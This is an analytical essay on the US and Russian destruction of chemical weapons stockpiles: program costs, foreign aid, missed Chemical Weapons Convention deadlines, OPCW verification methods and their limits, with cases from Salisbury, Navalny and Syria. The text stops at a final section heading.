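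Blue Grass, the smaller job, was probably more expensive because of the type of munitions it handled. Fixed costs do not explain the difference. Pueblo had only mustard, while Blue Grass had three agents and mostly rockets, so its workers had to adjust and retest more equipment. The Army's estimates in the 1990s show a similar pattern. According to GAO, the Army expected a small plant for bulk agent to cost $243 million to build and equip, and a large one for explosive munitions to cost $471 million.

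Technology added to the cost at both sites. Blue Grass paid for its unused waste reactors and then for outside incineration, and both sites bought detonation chambers. The acquisition report does not list these costs separately. These purchases may explain much of the difference between the two totals, but they cannot explain a fivefold gap in cost per ton.

### How much each cause added

No audit divides the American total by cause, but some of the figures give an idea of scale.

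In 1997 GAO reported that using fewer plants could save up to $2.6 billion, about a fifth of the estimated cost of destroying the stockpile. The saving was uncertain because the remaining plants would have had to run for longer. With a single national plant at Tooele, the Army would have paid for up to 770 extra months of storage, emergency planning and management, added up across all sites. If each of those months cost more than about $3.4 million, there would have been no saving.

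Transport would have cost even more. In 1987 the Army expected 400 safe containers to cost $96.4 million, but an official who had designed similar ones later said they could cost up to $2 million each, or $800 million in all. Emergency planning along the railway lines would have been extra, and nobody had estimated its cost.

These calculations assumed that a plant would cost less than $500 million to build and equip. Pueblo and Blue Grass each cost over $6 billion to build, run and close, so moving their weapons might have saved much more than GAO's figures suggest. In 1990, the Army moved more than 100,000 munitions out of West Germany for $61.6 million, or about $600 each. Blue Grass had about the same number, and moving them at ten times the cost would still have taken less than a tenth of what the Army spent on destroying them there. The receiving plant would also have needed money to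 process them, and Congress had banned the move. But the comparison suggests that building a plant at every depot was expensive, at least for the smallest stockpiles.

The direct cost of safety and environmental rules seems to have been modest. In 1996 the Army listed ways to save $673 million. Most of that, $398 million, would have come from leaving extra filters out of the pollution controls at six sites, and it was about 3 per cent of the estimated cost of destroying the stockpile. Emergency preparedness for nearby communities accounted for about $1 billion, or 8 per cent. The rules probably cost much more indirectly, because the Army had to keep paying staff and guarding weapons while it waited for permits.

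A rough comparison of the last two plants shows that delay cannot explain all of their cost growth. Compared with its original baseline, which the Pentagon reset in 2012, Pueblo's planned finish slipped by 46 months, from November 2019 to September 2023. Its estimated cost rose by $1.47 billion after inflation, or 31 per cent. If delay caused all of that increase, each month cost about $32 million. But Blue Grass kept its target of September 2023, and its cost still rose by $1.33 billion, or 25 per cent. Some of the extra money at Blue Grass went on repairs and additional equipment, which helped it to finish on time.

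The cost of changing technology is the hardest to estimate. The last two sites cost several times as much per ton as the earlier ones, but they had small stockpiles, first-of-a-kind designs and very long preparations, so the difference does not show that neutralisation itself is expensive.

The largest cost was probably time, in the sense of keeping nine separate organisations staffed for many years.

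### What Russia spent

Russian officials gave their totals in roubles, and the currency lost more than half its dollar value during the programme. In June 1997 a Russian general said the country needed more than 31 trillion roubles, or over $5 billion, according to RFE/RL (1997). Russia removed three zeros from its currency the following year, so his figure equals more than 31 billion of the later roubles.

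Russia had spent more than 330 billion roubles by March 2017, six months before it destroyed its last chemical weapon, according to Interfax's *Russia spends over 330 bln rubles to scrap chemical weapons* (2017). An earlier TASS report gives the programme's full cost as 371 billion roubles, of which Russia had spent 226 billion when it had destroyed 66 per cent of its stockpile. The final cost was therefore probably between 330 and 371 billion roubles.

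The cost in dollars depends on which exchange rate is used. TASS's *Russia to liquidate chemical stocks ahead of schedule in 2017* (2017) equates 330 billion roubles with $5.59 billion, using that month's exchange rate of about 59 roubles to the dollar. But Russia spent much of the money when the rouble was worth far more. Interfax's *Russia earmarks $678 million for chemical disarmament in 2006* gives that year's budget as 18.3 billion roubles, which implies a rate of 27 roubles to the dollar. At that rate, 330 billion roubles would be $12.2 billion.

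The lower figure almost certainly understates what Russia spent at the time. Deccan Herald (2011) reported that Moscow had allocated $7.18 billion by October 2011, when it had destroyed only about half of its weapons. The total must lie between that amount and about $12 billion. Since Russia spent the last part after the rouble had fallen, $10 billion is a reasonable middle estimate.

About 12 billion roubles, less than 4 per cent of the total, paid for schools, hospitals, roads and other facilities near the depots, which was a cheap way to win the regions' agreement.

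### What other countries paid

Foreign governments contributed money, equipment and construction work. No single list of contributions is complete, and the published figures mix pledges with payments. The table uses The Moscow Times' *Facility to Destroy Chemical Weapons Opens*, Space War's *Chemical Weapon Disarmament Rows*, 4NI's *MoD assists in destroying Russia's chemical weapons* and Interfax's *Russian Ammunition Agency chief praises Europe for help in scrapping chemical weapons*.

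| Donor | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than $1 billion by 2009 | Building Shchuch'ye | The Moscow Times |
| Germany | 34% of construction funding | Kambarka | Space War |
| Germany | €150 million offered | Leonidovka | Space War |
| Britain | About £60 million, pledged in 2002 over ten years | General assistance | 4NI |
| Canada | About £15 million | An 18 km railway at Shchuch'ye | 4NI |
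| Belgium, Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden | $49.5 million together, managed by Britain | Mostly Shchuch'ye | Space War |
| Finland | Nearly €1 million, an early figure | General assistance | Interfax |

Canada's money may appear twice in the table because Britain managed the railway project. The table leaves out Germany's $58 million for Gorny and Italy's aid for Pochep. The Government of Canada also names the Czech Republic, France, Poland, Switzerland and the European Union as donors.

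Pledges took years to turn into working equipment. Donors had contracted $585 million by the end of 2003. But apparently in November 2004, the Russian official Viktor Kholstov said that Russia's programme had received only $217 million, 7 per cent of the $3 billion needed to build the plants (Interfax's *$217Mln in aid invested in Russian chemical disarmament*). The two figures may also count different things, since some of the American money went to American contractors.

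If Russia did spend $10 billion, the American contribution alone was about a tenth of that, so total foreign aid was probably somewhat more than the tenth usually cited. The American money was concentrated on one plant, Shchuch'ye, where it amounted to more than $180,000 per tonne of agent, excluding operating costs and Russia's share of the construction.

### Russian and American costs per tonne

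Russia's program likely cost $7.2 billion to $12.2 billion, or $180,000 to $305,000 for each of its 39,967 tonnes. The American program cost $41.7 billion, or about $1.5 million for each of the 28,577 tonnes the country had in 1990. The American figure is in 2021 dollars and the Russian one is not, so adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap. The United States probably paid between four and eight times as much per tonne.

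Russia destroyed about 4.4 million munitions and the United States nearly 3.5 million, so the American cost was also several times higher per munition. Lower wages and construction costs in Russia must account for part of the difference. Russia also had fewer plants, shorter preparations and agent stored in tanks, which probably explain some of the rest.

Russia had only postponed some of its apparent saving, because it still had waste to treat and sites to clean up after 2017. The American estimates for Pueblo and Blue Grass include the cost of demolishing the plants. The American total also covers emergency planning, and the Russian total excludes foreign aid. These differences make the comparison too rough to show which country managed its money better.

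### What verification cost and who paid

There seems to be no published total for the cost of verifying the destruction. States with chemical weapons paid for inspections of their own stockpiles, and all OPCW members paid for its general work through annual dues.

When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it limited American dues to $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service. Over 26 years that would come to $650 million before adjusting for inflation, less than 2 per cent of what the country spent on destruction. The dues also paid for work unrelated to the stockpiles, such as inspections of chemical companies. But the Senate allowed exceptions to the limit for verification costs, so the American bill for inspections could have been higher.

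Cost also affected which inspectors did the work. Russian officials calculated that inspections under the 1990 agreement with the United States would cost more than OPCW inspections, and Russia argued that the Convention should replace the agreement. In 2003, American officials still wanted to keep the agreement.

Possessor states had to pay for their own inspections, which left the OPCW dependent on them to pay on time. The organisation had budget problems in the early 2000s, and the Congressional Research Service hoped that it would recover once members paid the dues and inspection bills they owed. The sums were small compared with the cost of the destruction plants, but the Service warned that verification would become less rigorous without enough money for staff and equipment.

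## What happened when the deadlines passed?

On 29 April 2012, the last date the Convention allowed, Russia still had about 15,000 tonnes of agent to destroy and the United States about 2,850. The other parties did not penalize either country or find that it had broken the Convention. Five months earlier they had voted, with only Iran against, for both countries to keep destroying their weapons under closer supervision and to finish by dates the two countries would choose themselves.

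### How the dates moved before 2007

Russia was the first to ask for more time. On 26 October 2001, before its first destruction plant had opened, it requested an extension to 29 April 2012, according to OPCW's *Proposal by the Russian Federation on Setting a Specific Date* (2006). In October 2003 the Conference of the States Parties agreed in principle that both countries could finish late, but set no final date for either. It also postponed the 45 per cent stage, to the end of 2007 for the United States and eventually to the end of 2009 for Russia.

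In April 2006 the United States formally asked for a deadline of 29 April 2012 in its *Request for Establishment of a Revised Date for the Phase 4 Deadline*, and added that it did not expect to finish by then. Its timetable left 6,522 tonnes, or 23 per cent of the stockpile, to be destroyed from 2013 to 2017. It suggested that the Executive Council might "consider how best to address this situation closer to the deadline". The Arms Control Association reports that Ambassador Eric Javits told other delegations his government had chosen 2012 "because that is the latest date the treaty allows us to ask for".

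The Conference granted the request on 8 December 2006, although the treaty limits an extension to the minimum necessary and the United States had said that even the maximum would be too short. A refusal would have put the United States in breach the following April without speeding up the work at its plants.

Five of the six states then with declared stockpiles received later final deadlines that day, according to OPCW's *Annual Chemical Weapons Convention Conference Concludes* (2006). The sixth, Albania, asked only for later intermediate deadlines because it still planned to finish on time. Together the six had destroyed just over 16 per cent of their weapons. The table shows how each state did except Libya, whose deadline was moved several times.

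| State | Final deadline after December 2006 | Finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 29 April 2007 (unchanged) | 4 July 2007 | 66 days late |
| South Korea | 31 December 2008 | 10 July 2008 | 174 days early |
| India | 28 April 2009 | 16 March 2009 | 43 days early |
| Russia | 29 April 2012 | 27 September 2017 | Nearly 5 years 5 months late |
| United States | 29 April 2012 | 7 July 2023 | Over 11 years 2 months late |

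The extensions came with conditions. Under OPCW's *Request by the United States of America* (2006), the United States had to submit a detailed plan each year as well as the 90-day reports the treaty required. Russia and the United States also agreed to host visits by the Council's chairperson, the OPCW's Director-General and representatives of other governments. The first visit in the United States was to the Anniston incinerator in October 2007.

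### How the smaller possessors did

South Korea and India finished before their extended deadlines. Their stockpiles were small, and India's was also fairly easy to handle. According to *India and its Obligations*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, less than 2 per cent of India's mustard was in shells and the rest was in bulk containers.

*Train Wreck* (2012), a long study of the missed deadlines by David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, overestimates the Indian and South Korean stockpiles at about 2,000 tonnes each. OPCW's *Status Report on the Progress Made by Those States Parties* (2008) gives a total of 29,070 tonnes of Category 1 weapons destroyed by five states. Subtracting the Russian, American and Albanian shares leaves about 1,620 tonnes, which was all of South Korea's stockpile and 97 per cent of India's, so the two countries had about 1,650 tonnes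 between them. If India had 1,044 tonnes, South Korea had about 600.

Albania had the smallest stockpile of the six and was the first to miss a final deadline. Its government apparently did not know until 2003 that it had any chemical weapons. The Conference required it to destroy 1 per cent of the stockpile by 15 January 2007, 20 per cent by 31 January and 45 per cent by 28 February. Then its incinerator reportedly burned out. On 27 April, two days before the final deadline, Albania told the Council that it would be late. It never applied for an extension, and the deadline for applying had passed a year earlier.

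OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2007) records that in late June the Council formally asked Albania, under the treaty's compliance provisions, to put the situation right and finish without further delay. The Council also stressed that the case was exceptional and should not set a precedent. Koplow, however, writes that the OPCW made no "overt, formal" response. Two weeks after the request, the OPCW celebrated Albania as the first country to destroy all its chemical weapons, but its announcement, *Albania the First Country to Destroy All Its Chemical Weapons* (2007), did not mention that Albania had finished late.

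### Why nobody could move the 2012 deadline

By 2010 both Russia and the United States had said they would probably miss the final extended deadline. The Moscow Times (2010) reported that in August a Russian ministry blamed the global financial crisis for the delay and said the country needed another two and a half to three years. Russia had destroyed about 48 per cent of its stockpile by then.

The treaty did not allow the parties to grant another extension. They could have amended it, but under Article XV a single negative vote defeats an amendment, and Iran opposed leniency. Reopening the text would also have let other governments propose changes. In 2010 the Conference had said that nothing should be done that might lead to "rewriting" the Convention.

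Punishment was also possible in theory. Article XII allows the Conference to suspend a state's rights under the treaty and to refer especially grave cases to the United Nations. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), an article in an American law journal, explains that the Conference can suspend a state's rights only after the Council has asked the state to fix the problem by a certain time and the state has failed to do so. The Council had made such a request to Albania but not to Russia or the United States, and it did not consider Article XII a workable option for them.

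The treaty was more flexible about weapons that one country had abandoned in another. The Council could itself change the time limit for those in exceptional circumstances, and in July 2006 it gave Japan until 29 April 2012 to destroy the chemical weapons it had left in China. Japan missed that date too, but by then the Council had endorsed a new plan that Japan and China had worked out together. The treaty's negotiators had not given the Council the same power over declared stockpiles, perhaps because they thought five extra years would be enough.

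For Russia and the United States, the Conference instead relied on its general powers to promote the treaty's aims and oversee how states carried it out.

### What the 2011 decision required

The Conference adopted decision C-16/DEC.11 on 1 December 2011. The full text, OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), covers Russia, the United States and Libya. It begins by repeating that no extension past 29 April 2012 is possible. The Council was to meet immediately after that date, and the Director-General was to tell it whether the three states had finished and how much remained. If they had not finished, the following rules would apply:

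- **Speed (3a).** The state had to destroy its remaining weapons "in the shortest time possible", with OPCW inspectors still verifying the work.
- **Cost (3b).** The state still had to pay for both destruction and verification.
- **Plan (3c).** The state had to submit a detailed plan with a planned completion date. The plan had to name each plant and give the types and approximate quantities of weapons that it would destroy each year.
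- **Progress reports (3d and 3e).** The state had to report to every regular session of the Council and answer for its progress in a closed briefing. The Director-General would report separately, using the inspectors' own information.
- **Reviews (3f to 3h).** The Conference would review progress every year. The Review Conference, a larger meeting that examines how the whole treaty is working, would do so in more depth.
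- **Visits (3j).** Russia and the United States would take turns hosting an annual visit by a Council delegation and the Director-General. The visitors would see destruction plants and also meet officials and, if possible, members of parliament.

The weakest part of the decision was its rule on plans. The Council would "consider and note" each plan, but it had no power under the decision to reject one or shorten the timetable. The state only had to take "appropriate measures" to meet its planned completion date, and the decision set no penalty for missing it.

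The preamble noted the "unequivocal commitment" of all three states to destroying their weapons, and stated that any failure to meet the deadline would have reasons unrelated to that commitment. The decision found no violation, since the deadline was still five months away, but it also did not provide for a finding once the date had passed.

The Council had approved the draft on 24 November by 39 votes to one, with Namibia absent. Russia, the United States and Libya, all Council members, voted for it. OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011) records a vote of 101 to one in the full Conference. The Conference normally works by consensus, so a vote was unusual. To reassure doubters, the Council put on record that the decision did not create an "open-ended timeline".

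The three states submitted their plans in 2012. Russia chose December 2015, Libya December 2016 and the United States September 2023. To meet its date, Russia had to destroy about 4,100 tonnes a year, close to the amount it destroyed in 2011. It later moved the date to 2020. In October 2016, Russia decided to finish by December 2017, which The Moscow Times' *Russia to Destroy Its Chemical Arsenal Early* (2016) described as early. It was earlier than the 2020 date but two years later than the date Russia chose in 2012.

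### The treaty deadline was never 2023

Many accounts describe September 2023 as an extended treaty deadline for the United States. Rozei (2023) writes in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* that the OPCW gave the country "two five-year extensions" and that these led to a final deadline of 30 September 2023. The Arms Control Association also called that date "treaty-mandated" in its 2022 brief.

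Both are mistaken, because the OPCW extended the final American deadline only once, to 29 April 2012. Two five-year extensions would in any case have run only to 2017. The confusion probably comes from the planned completion date of 30 September 2023, which the United States gave under the 2011 decision, and the end-of-2023 deadline that Congress set in American law. The country finished twelve weeks ahead of its plan, but more than eleven years after the treaty deadline.

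### Was it non-compliance?

Iran argued that missing the deadline was plainly non-compliance. In a July 2011 statement (OPCW, 2011), its delegation called for formal recognition of any non-compliance and said the matter should go to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Iran wanted all the parties, rather than the late states, to set any new deadline.

At the Conference that November, the Iranian ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, called the American position "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" and said that Washington had "set a bad precedent". Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC’s 2012 Deadline* notes that he did not mention Russia, although an Iranian statement earlier in the year had named both countries. The American ambassador, Robert Mikulak, dismissed the speech as a "political rant". Iran voted against the decision and said afterwards that it should have included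 recognition of non-compliance, a report to the UN, a short, fixed time limit, and a special conference to review progress.

Iran's legal argument was sound, although politics clearly shaped how it made its case. Koplow reached the same legal conclusion from the American side. He argued that both countries were in "material breach", a serious violation of an essential part of a treaty, and that the usual legal excuses, such as impossibility or events beyond a state's control, did not apply. The 2006 request supports him, since the United States had predicted its failure six years in advance. Koplow accepted that neither country acted in bad faith and that the remaining weapons had little military value. He still wanted the United States to admit the breach publicly and accept the consequences, even painful ones, because he thought it had a long-term interest in countries keeping their treaties.

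The best legal defence for the United States was the treaty's rule that states must give the highest priority to protecting people and the environment. *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* doubts that this rule could override the deadline. The United States did not explicitly rely on this defence in 2011, and it would not have excused Russia, whose main problem was money.

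Supporters of the decision cared more about getting the weapons destroyed. Sergey Batsanov, who had led the Soviet and then Russian delegation in the treaty negotiations, told the Arms Control Association that the text showed that "such things do not go unnoticed". He thought it reflected a "mature attitude" among governments with very different feelings about Moscow and Washington, and that Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme than with chemical weapons.

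Before the deadline passed, the international lawyer Rein Müllerson had made a similar case in *The Non-Respect of the Deadline for the Chemical Weapons Destruction* (2007), arguing that the original dates were unrealistic and that safety mattered more than meeting them. He thought sanctions would make sense only for something worse than lateness, such as an attempt to hide weapons. Most governments seem to have agreed. According to a CBW Events briefing written for the Review Conference that followed, most attributed the overruns to technical and economic problems rather than unwillingness to disarm.

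But Müllerson thought delay was harmful. Terrorists could still steal stocks that should have been gone, and inspectors had to keep watching those stocks instead of checking that nobody was making new weapons. For 2007, the OPCW budgeted for 200 inspections of industrial sites around the world and 187 missions to verify the storage and elimination of chemical weapons and their production facilities, nearly all of them in a handful of countries.

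The Conference could have recorded a breach without punishing anyone. That would have been more honest, and it seems unlikely to have slowed the work. But Russia and the United States might not have supported the decision, and the Conference needed both countries to accept the extra visits and reports. Iran's objection to self-chosen dates looks stronger in hindsight, because Russia missed its first one and nothing happened. Iran's warning about a bad precedent is difficult to test, since few states still had stockpiles to destroy.

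### Did the fixed date help anyway?

The early evidence from the United States is discouraging. Congress had set deadlines in law since 1985 but moved them each time the Army fell behind. In December 1991 Susan Livingstone, an assistant secretary of the Army, told a House subcommittee that "schedule will not be a primary driver for this program". The treaty deadline did not immediately make schedule a priority. The Pentagon slowed down Blue Grass in 2005 to save money, and in 2007 GAO found managers working towards 2017.

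The incinerators finished sooner than American officials had forecast. The 2006 timetable scheduled 5,647 tonnes at Anniston, Pine Bluff, Tooele and Umatilla for destruction after 2012, but all four sites had finished by January 2012. The approaching deadline may have helped, and the forecasts may also have been too cautious, as GAO complained at the time.

In Russia the intermediate deadlines had a clearer effect. Destruction sped up sharply before the extended 20 per cent deadline, and the government dealt with large munitions first because they counted for more towards the percentage targets. These targets were a few years away and Russia could reach them, whereas nobody in charge of Pueblo or Blue Grass after 2006 could have believed that those plants would meet the 2012 deadline.

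The 2023 deadline, which the United States had chosen itself, seems to have influenced American decisions more than any other. In 2021 Laura Gross, a State Department official, told a public meeting in Colorado that Russia, China, Iran and Syria were using or developing chemical weapons, and that she did not want them "to have the opportunity to use potential delays against us". The Arms Control Association used the same argument to urge Congress to fund the last two plants in full, when a House bill proposed $995 million for ACWA for the year. The association was campaigning for the money, so it had reason to stress the date, but ACWA's own choices also suggest that the date mattered. It gave up its waste reactors at Blue Grass in 2020 and added ways to destroy difficult munitions at both sites, largely to save time.

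Leaving the 2012 deadline in place probably added to this pressure. If the Conference had formally extended it to 2023, the United States would have been on schedule and its rivals would have had little to criticise. Instead, the United States was late every year. Putin raised the American delays when Russia finished in 2017, and Iran was still complaining about the missed deadline in April 2021 (OPCW, *Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2021).

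The evidence that the treaty deadline affected contractors is weaker. One of ACWA's bonus schemes gave the schedule little weight, and Congress allowed large rewards for finishing early only when the planned completion date was close.

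## How did inspectors confirm destruction, and what could they not confirm?

OPCW inspectors counted the weapons each state had declared, checked the depots until they were empty and stayed at each plant while it was operating. This gave other governments good reason to believe that the declared weapons were gone. But each state wrote its own declaration, and the inspectors had much weaker ways of finding anything it had left out.

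### The declaration and the first count

A declaration had to be detailed enough for an inspector to check. Under the Verification Annex, as reproduced by FAS, a state had to give the name and coordinates of every depot, a diagram showing each bunker, and the weight of each chemical there and how it was stored. For munitions it had to give the type, calibre, number and standard weight of agent in each, and for bulk agent the purity, if known. It also had to declare any large transfers of chemical weapons to or from other countries since 1946.

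Inspectors then visited each depot to check the chemicals and count the munitions. They could seal bunkers as they went, so that a broken seal would show if anyone had removed weapons during the count. They took the seals off afterwards unless both sides agreed to leave them.

Counting shells does not show what is in them. A state could in principle fill old shells with water, hand those over for destruction and keep the agent. Inspectors could therefore choose munitions for sampling and attach a tamper-evident tag to each. Opening a shell safely usually requires a destruction plant, so the annex allowed sampling to be delayed until the tagged shell arrived at one.

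### Keeping the weapons in place

After declaring its weapons, a state could move them out of a depot only to destroy them. It could do ordinary maintenance but could not replace the agent or the casings or change how a munition worked. Without that rule, an army could have modernised its stockpile while it waited for a destruction plant.

Inspectors kept returning until the depot was empty. They gave 48 hours' notice of each visit, and the state could not predict when they would come. On each visit they could recount everything, or only one building or one type of weapon, and they could leave monitoring instruments in place. A state could not replace thousands of missing shells in two days, though it might be able to hide a small irregularity.

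When a depot was empty, the OPCW confirmed this, removed its instruments and stopped the inspections.

### Approving each plant in advance

Before a plant opened, the OPCW also had to be satisfied that it could monitor the plant. The state supplied drawings of the building, pipes and instruments, along with flow rates, temperatures and operating manuals. Inspectors needed this detail partly because an extra pipe or tank could divert agent.

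| Minimum time before destruction began | Step |
|---|---|
| 270 days | The OPCW sends the state a draft inspection plan |
| 240 days | Inspectors make their first visit |
| 180 days | The Executive Council finishes reviewing the plan |
| 60 days | Inspectors gain access to install their instruments and carry out a final engineering review |

If any Council member objected, further consultations followed. Small programmes also went through the final review, and OPCW (2014) records two such reviews in Libya in 2013.

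The American plants at Johnston Atoll and Tooele were already burning weapons when the Convention took effect, so they could not follow this timetable. The annex allowed temporary arrangements for the first 390 days. After that, a working plant had to stop for up to 60 days while inspectors installed and tested their equipment.

These steps probably added little to the American and Russian delays. The plants took years to build, which left plenty of time for a nine-month review, and GAO's 2003 list of the causes of delay did not include inspections.

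### Watching the destruction

The state told the chief inspector at the plant what a shipment contained, and whether it included any tagged items, at least four hours before it left the depot. Inspectors checked the shipment when it arrived. They could then be present throughout the destruction and follow each batch from the holding area to the end product. They also checked that the operators had mutilated the metal parts so that nobody could refill the casings. They could use readings from the plant's own instruments if they could authenticate them.

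At Blue Grass, for example, the plant had destroyed 17,743 of its 51,740 sarin rockets by the end of 2022, and a count of the rockets in storage could confirm that the rest were still there. Each rocket held about 10.7 pounds (4.9 kg) of sarin, so the plant had destroyed about 95 US tons of sarin.

Totals such as 27,769.831 tonnes look more exact than they are. Much of that figure was probably calculated by multiplying the number of munitions by a standard fill weight, but the actual contents varied because of leaks and differences in the original filling.

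After each year of destruction, Russia and the United States reported how much they had destroyed at each plant, and the OPCW confirmed the amounts. The announcements in 2017 and 2023 were based on many years of these confirmations.

### How many inspectors this took

The OPCW carried out 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction plants, using 236,150 inspector days, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. That equals about 25 inspectors on site every day for 26 years, or one inspector day for every 306 kilograms of chemicals. The 46 plants must include smaller units and plants in other countries, since Russia and the United States had only sixteen large ones between them.

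An average inspection took 115 inspector days, presumably because a team stayed at a working plant for weeks before another team replaced it. The number of inspectors the OPCW needed therefore depended more on how many plants were open than on how many tonnes they destroyed. Blue Grass had less than 2 per cent of the American agent, but it was open for four years. The table shows how many main plants were open in both countries at the end of each year.

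| Year | United States | Russia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2002 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2007 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 2010 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2014 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2016 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2019 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The OPCW had to expand quickly after 2002 and then cut back. Its 2007 budget covered 187 missions related to chemical weapons. In 2016 it carried out only 64, along with 241 inspections of the chemical industry (OPCW, 2017). The 2016 total was 6,606 inspector days, excluding work on Syria, while destruction plants alone had needed an average of about 9,000 inspector days a year over the whole period.

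Checking depots took much less time than monitoring destruction plants. OPCW (2018) reports that five inspections at three depots used 163 inspector days in 2017. The following year, three inspections in Libya and the United States used 62 (OPCW, 2019). Few depots were left by then, but counting stored weapons occasionally also takes much less time than watching a plant continuously.

### What the OPCW announced

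On 27 September 2017 the OPCW announced the full destruction of the chemical weapons "possessed by the Russian Federation". On 7 July 2023 it confirmed that inspectors had verified the destruction of the last weapon from "the stockpiles declared by all States Parties".

The 2023 wording is more accurate. Inspectors knew what Russia had declared, but they could not know everything it possessed.

Neither announcement mentioned the missed deadlines. Three days after the second one, Bonnie Jenkins, a senior State Department official, said in The Hague that the United States had finished "in accordance with our obligations" (OPCW, 2023). The way the country destroyed its weapons did meet those obligations, but it finished after the deadline.

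In its 2023 announcement, the OPCW did not claim that the world was free of chemical weapons. It noted that four countries had not joined the treaty and that old and abandoned weapons still needed to be destroyed. Inspectors still had to monitor the closure of Pueblo and Blue Grass and the disposal of their waste.

### Why an accurate declaration can be incomplete

To check that a state has destroyed the weapons it declared, inspectors work through a list until nothing is left on it. Confirming that the state declared everything would require them to establish that there were no weapons anywhere else, in a country as large as Russia. The annex's rules for inspecting depots and plants cover only declared sites and give inspectors no right to search the rest of the country.

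More inspectors at the plants would not have found any undeclared weapons. If Russia had left 0.1 per cent of its stockpile out of its declaration, that would have been about 40 tonnes, enough to fill some 15,000 shells of the kind stored at Kizner, and every count at the seven declared depots could still have been correct.

Counting the weapons at declared depots cannot show whether a declaration is complete. When the Pentagon and Soviet officials disagreed about the size of the Soviet stockpile in 1990, for example, a count could not have shown whether the Pentagon was wrong or weapons were missing. Inspectors also need evidence such as old production records, interviews with former staff, samples from suspicious places or intelligence from other governments, which can expose contradictions but seldom gives a reliable total.

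### The Salisbury and Navalny poisonings

In March 2018, less than six months after Russia destroyed its last declared weapon, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The OPCW's designated laboratories confirmed the identification that April and found the chemical to be very pure. They did not say who had made it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack.

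In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. A German military laboratory found a Novichok-type agent in his samples. In October the OPCW's laboratories confirmed that he had been exposed to a nerve agent that was similar in structure to the Novichoks on the treaty's lists but was not itself listed.

Russia denied responsibility for both poisonings. Two weeks after the Salisbury attack, Putin said Russia had no such agents and had destroyed all its chemical weapons under international supervision. But the inspectors had confirmed only the destruction of declared weapons, and Russia had not declared any Novichoks. The parties did not add Novichoks to Schedule 1 until 2019, but Russia would still have had to declare any it held as weapons before then, because the Convention covers any toxic chemical that a state holds as a weapon.

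At a US Department of Defense briefing in July 2023, Mallory Stewart said Russia was keeping undeclared chemical weapons and had used them against the Skripals and Navalny. Kingston Reif added that, according to the State Department's compliance report, both Russia and Syria had undeclared stockpiles. Neither official gave a quantity or described the evidence.

The laboratory results are strong evidence that somebody could make or obtain Novichok agents after 2017. The case against Russia also depends on police and intelligence work, and on the Soviet origin of the agents. The case is convincing, but it doesn't show that Russia kept a large arsenal. An assassin needs only a tiny amount of nerve agent, which a small laboratory could make or store. Inspectors at seven military depots would have had almost no chance of finding it.

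### Toxic chemicals in Ukraine

The accusations about the war in Ukraine mostly concern other chemicals. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. Russia denied it and accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself. That month, the OPCW said neither side had yet provided enough evidence.

Ukraine then asked the OPCW for help. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a tear gas, and in 2025 it found CS in further samples. It did not say in its reports who had used the gas.

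The Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it, and chloropicrin has legal uses in farming. Using either against soldiers would violate the Convention, but it would not prove that Russia had hidden part of its old stockpile.

### The inspection nobody has requested

Under Article IX of the Convention, any party can ask for a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

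No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, even over Russia or Syria. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples. After the Navalny poisoning, 45 countries put formal questions to Russia in October 2021 under a milder provision of Article IX, the article that also covers challenge inspections. Russia responded with questions of its own.

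One likely reason is that a government has to name the place it wants searched, and it may not know where to look or may not want to reveal how it knows. The accused state can also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, which is long enough to move a few flasks. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could cite the result as proof of its innocence.

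The procedure is better suited to finding a large factory or depot, which is harder to move or clean. It may have deterred some states from building one, but there is no good way to measure that.

### Syria's declaration under Assad

Syria is the best evidence of how a false declaration can survive inspection. It joined the Convention in 2013 under President Bashar al-Assad, and other countries removed and destroyed its declared chemicals. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, but never accepted the declaration as accurate and complete.

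Inspectors had found signs that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020) describes a sample from a site at Barzah that contained a possible breakdown product of a Schedule 1 chemical. Two years later, Syria still had not explained it properly, and the OPCW had 19 unresolved questions about the declaration.

The Syrian government made it hard for inspectors to resolve outstanding issues. According to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), it ignored questions about why gas cylinders had been moved without authorisation and refused a visa to an inspector who had visited the country many times.

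In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, identify the facilities used for three attacks in 2017 and resolve the open questions. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended several of Syria's rights under the treaty, a penalty it had never imposed on Russia or the United States for missing their deadlines. Syria still did not hand over the missing weapons after the suspension.

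### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

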